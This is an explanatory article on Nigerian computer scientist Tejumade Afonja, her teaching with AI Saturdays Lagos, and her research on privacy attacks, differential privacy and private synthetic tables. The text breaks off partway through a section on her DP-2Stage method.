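# Tejumade Afonja on privacy risks and trustworthy machine learning

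## Afonja's work and what she has said in public about privacy

Tejumade Afonja (also written Tẹjúmádé Àfọ̀njá) is a Nigerian computer scientist who works on privacy in machine learning. She is a doctoral researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, and a co-founder of AI Saturdays Lagos, a volunteer group that has taught machine learning for free since 2018. Her work is part of trustworthy machine learning, the study of whether models are private, secure, fair, robust and reliable.

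Her research starts from the problem that hospitals, banks and public bodies hold records others could learn a great deal from, but usually cannot share them without exposing the people in them. One response is to train a model on the real records and have it produce artificial ones. How well this protects people depends on how much of the original records the model retains.

### A table that a hospital cannot share

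Suppose that a hospital in Lagos keeps the following table, in which all the patients are fictional.

| Age | Sex | District | Diagnosis | Nights in hospital | Back within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | F | Yaba | Heart failure | 9 | Yes |
| 34 | F | Ikeja | Malaria | 2 | No |
| 58 | M | Surulere | Type 2 diabetes | 5 | Yes |
| 45 | M | Yaba | HIV | 6 | No |
| 29 | F | Lekki | Asthma | 1 | No |

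Tabular data is data arranged in rows and columns, usually with one person per row. A hospital might want a model that predicts, on the day a patient goes home, whether that patient will be back within a month. A developer would feed thousands of such rows, called the training data, to a learning algorithm, which would adjust the model until its predictions matched the outcomes recorded in the last column reasonably well.

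A single hospital often has too few rows for this, particularly for uncommon diseases, and the people best able to build the model may work elsewhere. So the hospital has good reason to share the table. But it owes its patients confidentiality, and deleting their names is not enough to protect it. Someone who knows that a 45-year-old colleague from Yaba spent most of last week in this hospital can find the only row that fits and learn that the colleague has HIV. This is a linkage attack, in which the attacker joins a table without names to outside information.

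Age, sex and district can easily single out a patient in a hospital's table. Eighty possible ages, two sexes and fifty districts make 8,000 combinations. If 2,000 patients fell into those combinations at random, about 78 percent of them would be the only person in the table with their combination. Real patients cluster, which lowers the figure, but every further column, such as length of stay or date of admission, gives an outsider another way to single somebody out. The hospital could blur the columns, for instance by giving ages in ten-year bands, but then it has to guess what outsiders already know. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, calls simple anonymization a fragile defense because nobody can easily predict all the ways people might query or link a large dataset.

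Another option is to use a generative model, which learns the patterns in a dataset, such as how age relates to diagnosis and diagnosis to length of stay, and produces new examples that resemble the data. After training on thousands of rows like the ones above, it might produce a 66-year-old woman from Surulere with heart failure who stayed eight nights and came back within the month. The hospital never treated such a woman, but her row fits the pattern. Artificial records that stand in for real ones are called synthetic data. A university could develop its prediction model on a file of these records while the original table stayed in the hospital.

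In *Synthetic Tabular Data*, a survey of the field, Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) write that synthetic data is often presented as a way to replace a sensitive dataset of fixed size with an unlimited supply of matching data, free of privacy concerns. But synthetic data is not automatically private. A generative model trained on only the five rows above could do little except repeat them with small changes, and the synthetic file might well include the man from Yaba and his diagnosis. This is a problem with small tables, which are what many hospitals have. Afonja wrote her master's thesis on generative models for small tables.

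### From mechanical engineering to CISPA

Afonja came to machine learning from mechanical engineering, in which she earned a first-class degree from Ladoke Akintola University of Technology in 2015, according to the Nigerian outlet The Benchmark. In her second year there, NASA's Curiosity rover made her wonder whether machines think, a story she has told in most of her interviews. She recalled in *Tejumade Afonja*, a December 2018 interview with Tech Women Lagos, that as a student she believed only computer scientists were supposed to program. She learned to code only after her degree, built website front ends for 2ilabs, and then became an engineer at InstaDeep, an AI company that sells to businesses.

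Afonja gave the fullest account of what followed to Kliebenstein (2022), in *We will be at a disadvantage if we don’t build our skills*, an interview on CISPA's website. She said her software work between 2016 and 2019 included chatbots, dashboards and a privacy-preserving conferencing app. The app is the earliest sign of privacy work in her career, though she did not explain how it protected its users. Meanwhile, teaching at AI Saturdays Lagos had made her realize how little she knew about the mathematics of machine learning, and in 2019 she moved to Germany for a master's in computer science at Saarland University. In her first semester she took a course on machine learning and cybersecurity from Mario Fritz, a professor at CISPA. At the end of the first lecture, she asked him to supervise her thesis.

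Before the thesis, Afonja did a remote internship in the summer of 2020 with Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, studying models that recognize who is speaking and how an attacker might steal one. The attacker can send recordings to the model over the internet and see its answers, but cannot look inside it. In an attack called model extraction, the attacker repeatedly queries the model with a large collection of substitute recordings and trains a copy on the answers. The attacker can then experiment on the copy in private to find an adversarial example, here a recording altered so that the model takes one speaker for another. Afonja told Kliebenstein that the real-life consequences would be severe if such an attack succeeded. It would harm the model's owner and anyone who relies on the model to tell voices apart, but extraction copies what a model does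 and need not reveal anything about the people whose voices trained it.

Afonja joined Fritz's group as a research assistant and began generating private synthetic cohorts of genetic data, that is, artificial groups of patients. She then wrote her master's thesis on small tables, and had just finished the degree when Kliebenstein interviewed her in December 2022. Her website now describes her doctoral research, advised by Fritz, as developing methods for generating and evaluating private synthetic tabular data, with an emphasis on health care. Evaluation matters as much as generation, because a hospital that has a synthetic patient table still needs a way to find out whether it is useful and safe.

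Outside her doctorate, Afonja worked with Vibrant Emotional Health during a summer fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University on routing calls so that people in a mental health crisis would reach help sooner. From 2019 to 2021 she helped organize a workshop on machine learning for the developing world at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and she led it in 2020. In 2025 she was a student researcher at Google DeepMind, though her website does not list the post. She was also one of the general chairs of that year's Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers, which met in Kigali.

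Afonja's main position does not seem to have changed in 2026, as her CISPA staff page, *Tejumade Afonja*, still listed her as a PhD student in June. Some of the publications on the page concern private or synthetic tables, including one on gene expression data. Others concern African-accented speech, the fairness of loan decisions and the collection of data about food from many regions.

### AI Saturdays Lagos

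The second group of papers owes something to the Lagos chapter of AI Saturdays, an international programme of free study groups. Afonja and Oluwafemi Azeez started the Lagos classes in January 2018, when the programme was already running in other countries. Kosisochukwu Ugwuede, who profiled Afonja for TechCabal in October 2019, wrote that it reached more than 60 countries. A cohort usually meets for sixteen Saturdays. The organizers work through open courses from universities such as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Amsterdam, and provide the instructor, classmates and timetable that a student watching the videos alone would lack.

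Afonja told Kliebenstein that on a typical day students had a theory class from ten until noon and put its ideas into practice from one until three. They also had assignments and a personal or group project, and those who met the requirements received a certificate. Before the pandemic, between 40 and 100 people attended in person. Afterwards the classes moved online, and Afonja taught from Germany.

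The early cohorts were harder to run. Sessions lasted at least nine hours, so the organizers had to find a hall, an internet connection and food, which they paid for with company sponsorship and online fundraising. Afonja told TechCabal that about 60 percent of students in the first three cohorts stayed to the end, but acknowledged that the team had kept poor attendance records. Ugwuede counted 13 women in a class of more than 70. By 2022 Afonja put the share of women at perhaps 30 percent and said she would not be satisfied until there was a balance.

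AI Saturdays Lagos reports that it taught more than 1,000 Nigerians over its first seven cohorts. In 2021 the founders registered a non-profit, TRI AI, to extend the work across Africa, and the classes are now called TRI AI Saturdays. TRI AI's *An organisation advancing AI in Africa* lists Afonja as co-founder and director of programmes. The teaching has changed too. According to TRI AI, students in the 2025 cohort watched recorded lectures during the week and used Saturdays for discussion. For the tenth cohort, which was due to start on 31 May 2026, the group adopted a Google DeepMind course that includes practical work on small language models.

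Members have also produced datasets, including ChowNet, a collection of Nigerian food images, and SautiDB-Naija, a set of recordings of Nigerian-accented English. Both help address the shortage of such data in large public datasets.

### Interviews, essays and talks

Afonja has spoken in public far more about this teaching than about privacy. The remaining main sources are two interviews and an essay. AI4D, a network for AI in development, filmed the first interview, *Tejumade Afonja form AI Saturdays Lagos on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), at a workshop in Nairobi. The second is AIhub's *DataLike* (2024). Afonja wrote the essay, *Building Africa’s AI Future Together* (2025), for the Indaba.

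| Date | Source | Kind | What she says about privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Tech Women Lagos | Interview | Nothing |
| April 2019 | AI4D | Filmed interview | Nothing |
| October 2019 | TechCabal | Profile with quotations | Nothing |
| December 2022 | Kliebenstein | Interview | The conferencing app, model extraction, private genetic data, her reasons for choosing the field |
| April 2024 | AIhub | Interview | Names it as her doctoral topic |
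| November 2025 | Afonja | Essay | Nothing directly; mentions trust in AI and ownership of data |

The three early pieces don't mention privacy, which is unsurprising because they date from before Afonja moved into privacy research. They mostly present data as something Africa lacks. When AI4D asked about her dream project, she named both funding for communities like her own and the food image collection, which was going slowly because someone had to go out and photograph the meals. Photographs of food put hardly anyone at risk. With medical records the difficulty is nearly the reverse, because the hospital has already collected the data and the risk comes from releasing it.

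The Kliebenstein interview is the only source that has much on why Afonja chose the field. She said there that AI reflects and worsens society's biases, and that language models perform poorly on African languages. She gave these limitations as her reason for working where machine learning, privacy and security meet. Among other things, she wanted to "develop formal proofs and robustness guarantees" and to give people more accurate expectations of what AI can do. Her later research fits that interest in proofs, since she and her co-authors use differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what one person's record can change. But she did not name differential privacy in the interview, or say how an attacker might learn about a patient from a trained model. The only attack she described in any detail was model extraction.

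In the same interview, Afonja described the Sauti Project, which asks volunteers to read texts aloud and then sorts the recordings by accent. She said any Nigerian would probably recognize her as a Yoruba speaker from her voice. A voice can also identify an individual, as anyone who had studied speaker recognition would know. The interviewer did not ask what protection the volunteers have, and Afonja did not bring it up.

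The Indaba essay comes closest to discussing privacy where Afonja mentions workshop discussions about trust in AI and about Africans owning the data and technologies they build. Ownership overlaps with privacy but doesn't guarantee it. A Nigerian hospital could own its patient table, train its own model on it in Lagos, and still expose the man from Yaba. Elsewhere in the essay, she describes the vast amounts of data people generate every day as material for chatbots that answer voters' questions and for forecasts in farming and health care, but she doesn't discuss the risks to those people.

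There appear to be no public recordings, slides or transcripts of any talk in which Afonja discusses membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) or data reconstruction (recovering what the record contained). In 2025 she presented at a privacy workshop in Bertinoro, Italy, at a general assembly in Brussels, and at the DSA summer school. The first two were events of ELSA, a European research network for safe and secure AI. ELLIS's notice for the Bertinoro meeting of 16 to 21 March, *ELSA Workshop on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, gives the themes as privacy in machine learning generally and in federated learning, where several institutions train one model without pooling their data, but it doesn't list the speakers. The NeurIPS archive has a 2020 item under her name, *Introduction of Invited Talk 1*, in which she introduces another speaker. Her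 technical account of privacy is in her papers, and because she wrote most of them with colleagues, the arguments in them belong to the group.

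## How models reveal training data and what differential privacy guarantees

A hospital that keeps its patient table private but shares a model trained on it has still released something computed from every row. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call this indirect leakage. Encryption and access controls can stop outsiders from reading the table itself, but they don't prevent indirect leakage, because the attacker works from the model the hospital shared.

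### What an attacker can learn

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record, or most of it, and works out whether that record was in the training data. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers content they did not have, such as a patient's diagnosis or an entire record. Model extraction gives the attacker a working copy of the model, but may not reveal information about any patient.

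The speaker identification work that Afonja described to Kliebenstein was model extraction, and she and her co-authors published it as *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (2022). Extraction methods designed for image models failed when applied directly to sound, so the team used a generative model to synthesize queries, selected which ones to keep for training the copy, and reached high accuracy.

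Membership inference yields much less information than reconstruction, but it can still harm someone, depending on what the people in the dataset have in common. The standard example, which appears in MIT CSAIL's *Data Privacy and Security* lecture, is a model trained only on patients with HIV. Anyone who establishes that a neighbor's record was in the training data learns that the neighbor has HIV, even if the model never outputs a diagnosis. Membership in the mixed hospital table from Lagos would reveal only that someone had been a patient there.

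### Why training records stand out

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training records. The model learns patterns that apply to new records, but it also fits the peculiarities of individual training records. As a result, Strobel and Shokri explain, predictions tend to be more accurate and more certain for training records than for new ones. For example, a model that predicts hospital readmission might give a patient in its training data a 95 percent chance of returning, but give a nearly identical patient from another hospital a 75 percent chance.

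The simplest membership attack classifies a record as part of the training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. This can produce false positives on easy records. A model will probably predict correctly that a 29-year-old who spent one night in hospital with asthma won't be readmitted, even if it wasn't trained on her record. Stronger attackers correct for this by training reference models on similar data, some with the record in question and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles more closely.

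Reconstruction exploits the same weakness. An attacker can give a language model the beginning of a record and let it continue, or generate many records and keep those to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. A correct completion does not always mean that the model memorized a patient. If the model fills in "heart failure" for a 71-year-old woman who stayed nine nights in hospital, it may have picked a common diagnosis. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) introduces tests to help distinguish memorization of a patient from generalization in models of health records.

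### The attacker in the DP-2Stage paper

Afonja's group set out whom they want to defend against in a paper on generating private tables with language models. The attacker that Afonja, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DP-2Stage*, describe wants to infer information about individuals in the training data, by membership inference among other means. This attacker has the trained model, with all its internal numbers, and unlimited computing power. They contrast this "white-box" access with a "black-box" setting in which the attacker sees only the synthetic data. (Elsewhere, "black-box" usually describes someone who can query the model.)

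A defense that holds against the attacker with the model also holds against the attacker with the synthetic file, because anyone with the model can run it to produce such a file. This is the post-processing property of differential privacy. Further computation on a protected result cannot weaken the protection, as long as it does not use the private data again. A hospital that deleted synthetic rows after comparing them with real patients' records would break that condition.

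A synthetic file's resistance to attack does not show that the hospital can safely publish the model that generated it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) therefore separates a model audit, in which the tester attacks the model, from a weaker data audit, in which the tester has only synthetic examples. The drawback of planning for the stronger attacker is that a hospital has to add enough noise to protect the model even if it intends to publish only the file.

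### The definition and the limit that follows from it

The defense Afonja and colleagues chose is differential privacy. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two tables E and E′ that differ by one record, and for any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(E) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(E′) ∈ O] + δ

M is the whole training procedure, which has to involve chance, and M(E) is the model it produces from table E. Either table may be the one with the extra record. O is a set of possible models, such as all those that give the man from Yaba a low risk of readmission. Pr is a probability over the random choices made in training, so the inequality compares how likely training is to produce a model in O with his record and without it.

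The privacy budget, ε, sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1, and if δ is also 0, no record has any effect and the model can learn nothing. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. δ is an amount by which a probability may exceed the ε limit, though Afonja and colleagues describe it as the probability that the mechanism fails. A hospital could publish each patient's row unaltered with probability δ and still satisfy the definition, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of patients.

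The definition of differential privacy does not depend on what an attacker knows. According to *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε, the protection holds even against someone who knows every record but one. A hospital using differential privacy does not have to guess what other data outsiders could link to its table, as it would if it only made the values in the columns less precise.

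The limit on membership inference takes one substitution. Any such attack amounts to a rule that looks at the trained model and announces "in" or "out". Let O be the set of models for which the rule announces "in", E the table with the man's record and E′ the table without it. Then Pr[M(E) ∈ O] is the true positive rate, the chance of correctly calling him a member. Pr[M(E′) ∈ O] is the false positive rate, the chance of calling him a member when he is not. Therefore

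true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7 percent. An attacker who tested 2,000 patients and 2,000 outsiders would wrongly flag about 20 outsiders and catch at most 54 patients on average. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, calculate that the best attack does reach 2.7 percent against one standard kind of noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0, so the limit is not overcautious in general.

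At ε = 8 the same formula gives 2,981 percent, which rules out nothing. The definition also applies to the models for which the attacker announces "out", and this gives another limit:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate − δ)

At ε = 8, the guarantee would still allow an attacker who wrongly accused 1 percent of outsiders to identify up to 99.97 percent of the patients.

That is the worst case among all procedures with this ε and δ, and many do better. A real procedure satisfies a series of such pairs, with a smaller δ for every larger ε, and the full series is more restrictive than any one pair. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) provides conversions for Gaussian noise, the bell-curve noise used in most private training. The right-hand column below uses these conversions.

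| ε (with δ = 0.00001) | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives, from ε and δ alone | The same, for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 26% |

Gomez and colleagues want researchers to report a number that reflects the full analysis. A hospital told only "ε = 8" can't tell whether its patients have the protection in the middle column or the right-hand one. Even under the fuller analysis, some large budgets still give weak protection. The US Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. Terada and colleagues show that, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the underlying guarantee is as strict as ε = 4.25, which still allows a true positive rate of about 70 percent. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that organizations may use the label "differential privacy"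 to imply a protection that large budgets do not provide.

The limit also applies to reconstructing a person's record, except that the attacker's chance of success without the model replaces the false positive rate, as Gomez and colleagues explain. Suppose a coworker knows the man was in the hospital and considers five diagnoses equally likely. The coworker would guess right 20 percent of the time without the model, and ε = 1 allows that to rise to 54 percent with it. A budget that keeps confident membership claims rare may therefore still let the model make a diagnosis much easier to guess. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) similarly points out that ε does not directly give the accuracy of a reconstruction, which is what matters when participation is already known.

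*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) describes an attack on random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The paper found that forests could satisfy differential privacy and still leak a significant portion of their training data. It concluded that the design of the private procedure matters as well as its privacy budget, and recommended that developers try reconstruction attacks before releasing a model.

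### How DP-SGD meets the definition

A neural network learns from gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the model to reduce its error on that example. Ordinary training, called stochastic gradient descent or SGD, averages the gradients of a random batch of examples, changes the model slightly, and repeats this many times. A patient with an unusual record can produce a very large gradient and pull the model toward it. DP-SGD, the method that Afonja and colleagues use, limits that pull and then hides what remains of it:

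1. Draw a random batch, in which each record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length down to that length.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random Gaussian noise to the total.
5. Update the model with the noisy result.
6. Count the privacy budget spent on the step, and go back to the beginning.

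Suppose the clipping length is 1 and two patients have gradients of length 0.6 and 12. Clipping leaves the first unchanged and shortens the second to 1. Removing the second patient then changes the total by at most 1, instead of 12. Because no patient can change the total by more than 1, the trainer knows how much noise will mask any one of them. Gomez and colleagues analyze a run on 50,000 small images in which the noise had a standard deviation of 9.4 times the clipping length. That much noise hides a single example's gradient, but each batch had about 16,000 examples, and what their gradients had in common was still detectable.

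Every step reveals a little, so the costs add up. Afonja and colleagues track them with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart the possible results are with and without one record. They calculate the cost of a single step, ξ, from the amount of noise and the chance that a record enters the batch. They then multiply it by the number of steps, T, and convert the total:

ε = the minimum over α of [T × ξ(α) + log((α − 1)/α) − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1)]

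Here α is an adjustable setting of the divergence. Each value gives a valid ε, so they take the smallest.

With the same batch size, noise and number of training steps, patients at a small hospital get a weaker privacy guarantee because each record is used more often. With batches of 100, a record in a table of 100,000 enters one step in a thousand on average, while a record in a table of 1,000 enters one in ten. More noise would restore the guarantee but make the model worse. Among the image models that Gomez and colleagues tabulate, accuracy fell from 81.4 percent at ε = 8 to 56.8 percent at ε = 1, which helps explain why developers accept large privacy budgets. Generating synthetic records after training uses no more of the privacy budget, because it is post-processing.

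The count is also pessimistic because it allows for an attacker who saw every noisy update, whereas the attacker in the *DP-2Stage* threat model has only the finished model. According to *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), calculating a suitably tight guarantee for neural networks against an attacker without the intermediate updates is an open problem.

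### The insurer and the patient

Afonja and colleagues illustrate the benefit to patients with a hypothetical insurance company that analyzes a model trained on medical data and then raises a patient's premium. They write that, because of differential privacy, the increase "cannot be directly attributed" to the inclusion of that patient's data, which they call plausible deniability.

The strength of this deniability depends on ε. Suppose that without her record, there is a 10 percent chance that training produces a model that leads the insurer to raise her premium. With her record, that chance can be at most 27 percent at ε = 1. She then has some grounds for saying that her premium would have risen anyway, although her participation may have nearly tripled the risk. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone would allow the chance to rise to more than 99.9 percent, which leaves her little basis for that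 argument.

Even a very strict budget doesn't protect her from what the model reveals about people like her. Suppose it shows that women over 70 who spend more than a week in hospital with heart failure usually return within a month. The insurer knows from her application that she fits this description and charges her more. It would have done so even if she had kept her record out of the table, because hundreds of other patients' records establish the pattern. Strobel and Shokri think a useful model should reveal general patterns, and that a privacy violation means learning something about an individual beyond them. By that standard nobody has violated her privacy, but she still pays the higher premium. Preventing that would take a rule about what insurers may use to set prices.

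### What attacks can prove

A mathematical guarantee protects patients only if the software implements it correctly. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations, including miscalculated limits on how much one record can change a result. They ran the programs on tables that differed by one record and inspected their internal workings during the runs.

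An auditor can also test a guarantee from outside by using the membership limit to calculate a minimum ε from an attack's success rates. If an attack has a true positive rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. With enough trials to rule out chance, this result refutes any claim that ε = 1. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) defines the goal of an audit as this kind of refutation.

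A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may succeed. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) proposes using the ε found by attack as a measure of a model's privacy, but acknowledges that it reflects only the current set of attacks. Papernot (2026), Afonja's former internship supervisor, argued in *Am I a Member?*, a talk at Cambridge, that regulators cannot rely on membership attacks alone because regulators lack information that developers have. He said that relying on these attacks alone can create a false sense of privacy, and called for guarantees built into the algorithm, which outsiders could verify using cryptography.

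Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) make nearly the opposite criticism in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that treating it as the measure of privacy exaggerates the risk and leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary defenses.

Recent experiments partly support both sides. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. For comparison they used the released model, whose training was the same except for the inserted documents. A real attacker would not have such a good reference. Even with this advantage, their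 main attack caught only 3.8 percent of new documents inserted once, at a 1 percent false positive rate. A refined score raised this to 8.8 percent, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised it to 31.4 percent. When papers were inserted repeatedly, the attack began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight exposures.

A rate as low as 3.8 percent supports Jebreel and colleagues for the typical document, but it is above the 2.7 percent that ε = 1 allows. The differential privacy limit also applies to every record, including unusual ones that are hidden in an average.

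In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how well a strong attack could identify members of the training data. The attack's score was how often it ranked a random member above a random non-member, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The score stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, but rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most strongly identified as members, 713 were members. None was practical to reconstruct, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A membership test is therefore a poor guide to whether text can be reconstructed. On other material, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long, nearly verbatim passages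 and in some cases whole books.

Hospitals should look more closely at results for fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset. Afonja and her co-authors make their table generators this way. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a new attack that identified 19.8 percent of the training records in one dataset at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for the best earlier attack. A hospital that tested such a model with only the earlier attack would have underestimated the leak by about half.

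## Synthetic tables as a way to share sensitive data

Synthetic data can leak information about real patients even though no row describes one of them, unless training limits how much any one person's data can affect the model.

### MIDST, a contest to attack synthetic tables

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center, ran a contest from December 2024 to February 2025 to measure this leak. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The organizers trained standard diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records, on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank's public dataset. For each model, contestants received a list of transactions, half from the training data and half from elsewhere in the dataset, and rated how likely each was to be a training record. The score was the true positive rate at a false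 positive rate of 10 percent, so random guessing would get about 10 percent. The 71 participants made more than 700 submissions, and one team won all four tracks.

| What the attacker had | Best score, single table | Best score, several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its synthetic data | 46% | 35% |
| The synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

Contestants could practice on 30 models whose training data the organizers had revealed. A real attacker would have to build such models. However, *Privacy Potions for Production*, a 2026 white paper by the Vector Institute and four companies, found that attacks stayed highly effective when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the training data and the model's design.

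At this false positive rate, a guarantee of ε = 1 would have limited any attack to a true positive rate of about 27 percent. The attacks on the models exceeded that limit, but the attacks on the synthetic data alone did not. Someone who tested only the synthetic data could not have used these scores to distinguish the contest's models from models trained with ε = 1.

The scores show that the models leak information about their training data, but an attacker could not use these attacks to identify training records confidently. The bank's dataset has about a million transactions. If an attack as good as the best one were applied to all of them, it would correctly flag about 9,200 of the 20,000 training records and wrongly flag about 98,000 others. Shafieinejad and colleagues caution that other kinds of generator may leak more or less than diffusion models.

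The white paper found that larger training tables improved both privacy and quality. Generating far more synthetic rows than there were real ones made privacy worse, particularly when the training table was small.

### MargCTGAN and the shortage of rows

Small tables also produce worse synthetic data. In *MargCTGAN*, Afonja, Chen and Fritz (2023) compared three generators as the training table shrank from full size to 40 rows. CTGAN and TableGAN are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces rows while another learns to tell them from real ones. TVAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each row into a short code and learns to rebuild it. They tested the generators on four public tables, including one of hospital discharges in Texas.

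They started with nine measures and kept four, because measures of the same property tended to give similar results. One measures utility, which is how useful the data is for a task, and the rest measure fidelity.

| Property | How they measured it | Question for the hospital in Lagos |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for a task | Train a classifier on synthetic rows, test it on real ones | Can it predict readmission? |
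| Single columns | Histogram intersection, the overlap between real and synthetic distributions | Is the share of patients in their seventies right? |
| Pairs of columns | Difference between the real and synthetic correlations | Do older patients still stay longer? |
| Joint distribution | Distance from each synthetic row to the closest real one | Could this row be a patient? |

On the full tables, CTGAN and TVAE were about equally useful. CTGAN deteriorated sharply with fewer rows, and its relative error was as high as 57 percent at around 640 rows. TVAE was more robust, but its rows were closer to real records than other real records were, a possible sign of copying. TVAE also handled categories poorly, while CTGAN did worse on numbers. TableGAN was the worst at preserving correlations.

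MargCTGAN is CTGAN with an extra training target. It first applies principal component analysis, which replaces the columns with the same number of uncorrelated combinations of them. If age and length of stay rise together, for example, one combination might follow their common rise and another the gap between them. The generator then pays a penalty when the mean or standard deviation of any combination differs between real and generated rows:

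penalty = ‖mean(f(real)) − mean(f(generated))‖ + ‖SD(f(real)) − SD(f(generated))‖

Here f is the transformation into uncorrelated combinations. A few hundred rows can be enough to estimate a mean reasonably well, even when they are too few to train a good discriminator. MargCTGAN was more useful than CTGAN at every table size and matched single columns better than the other generators. TVAE was generally still the most useful for prediction.

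MargCTGAN has no formal privacy guarantee. It uses the real means and standard deviations without adding noise, and in a table of 40 patients each patient contributes a fortieth of every mean. The paper checks for memorization only by measuring distance to the closest record among real rows held out of training, so it does not directly detect copies of training rows. The Vector Institute found that such distances often stayed flat while the success of membership attacks changed considerably. A hospital could use MargCTGAN to get better synthetic data from a small table, but it would need other evidence of privacy before publishing that data.

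### Private gene expression data

Afonja was one of three equal first authors on *Towards Biologically Plausible and Private Gene Expression Data Generation* (Chen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2024), which tested generators with differential privacy on medical data. The team used 1,181 samples from patients with leukemia, patients with other diseases and healthy people. Each sample recorded the activity of thousands of genes, of which the team kept 958.

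They compared five generators at privacy budgets from ε = 5 to ε = 100, because none gave reasonable results below 5. A VAE and a GAN used DP-SGD. RON-Gauss fitted a multidimensional bell curve with noise added to its mean and covariance. Private-PGM and PrivSyn use marginals, which are tables of counts for one or a few columns, such as the number of patients with each diagnosis in each age band. Both methods add noise to the counts and then produce rows that match them as closely as possible.

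On the usual test of utility, classifiers trained on data from Private-PGM, PrivSyn or RON-Gauss identified the disease class with an accuracy within 7.4 percent of the real-data result, even at ε = 5. But acute myeloid leukemia and the "other" group made up 1,142 of the 1,181 samples, and the three remaining leukemias had only 12 to 14 each. A classifier could get every rare leukemia wrong and still be about 97 percent accurate.

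The team then checked the synthetic data for two things a biologist would want. One was differential expression, meaning which genes are more or less active in one disease than another. Without privacy protection, the VAE recovered more than 75 percent of these differences, but only about half at ε = 100. Private-PGM did best at ε values of 50 or less, but its false positive rate rose to about 35 percent.

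The other was co-expression, in which genes become more or less active together because they take part in the same process. With differential privacy, four of the five generators produced no strong co-expression, and the VAE produced many strong links that do not exist in the real data. A researcher who used such a file to decide which genes to study together would waste time on false links.

Private-PGM and PrivSyn lost co-expressions partly because the team, to save computation and privacy budget, had them count each gene alone and with the disease label, but not with other genes. The 958 genes form more than 458,000 pairs. Changing the privacy budget barely affected how many co-expressions the two methods preserved, which suggests that less noise would not have fixed the problem.

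The study also tested attacks on the VAE. Without differential privacy, an attacker with access to the model ranked a member above a non-member about 95 percent of the time, and an attacker with only the synthetic data did so 61 percent of the time. At ε = 100, both figures fell to about 52 percent, close to guessing. This is encouraging for the typical patient, but a guarantee that loose promises almost no protection to an unusual one. The guarantees also don't cover data preparation, such as calculating each gene's average, and they treat the share of each disease as public. Chen, Kerkouche and colleagues write that protecting these steps could make the data considerably less useful.

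### DP-2Stage and the cost of learning column names

The language models behind chatbots learn from text, so a table must first be converted into text. In *DP-2Stage*, Afonja and colleagues use a format from earlier work that turns each row into a sentence, such as "age is 32, sex is female, income is >50k". They fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the next piece of each sentence. The model can then write new rows, which a program converts back into a table.

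DP-SGD clips a single gradient for the whole row, so all the words in the sentence share one limit. Part of the clipped gradient teaches the model that "is" follows "age" and that a comma follows a value. These patterns are the same for every patient and are not secret, but the model has to learn them from noisy gradients. In the experiments, models trained this way remained poor at predicting the column names and connecting words.

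DP-2Stage teaches the format first:

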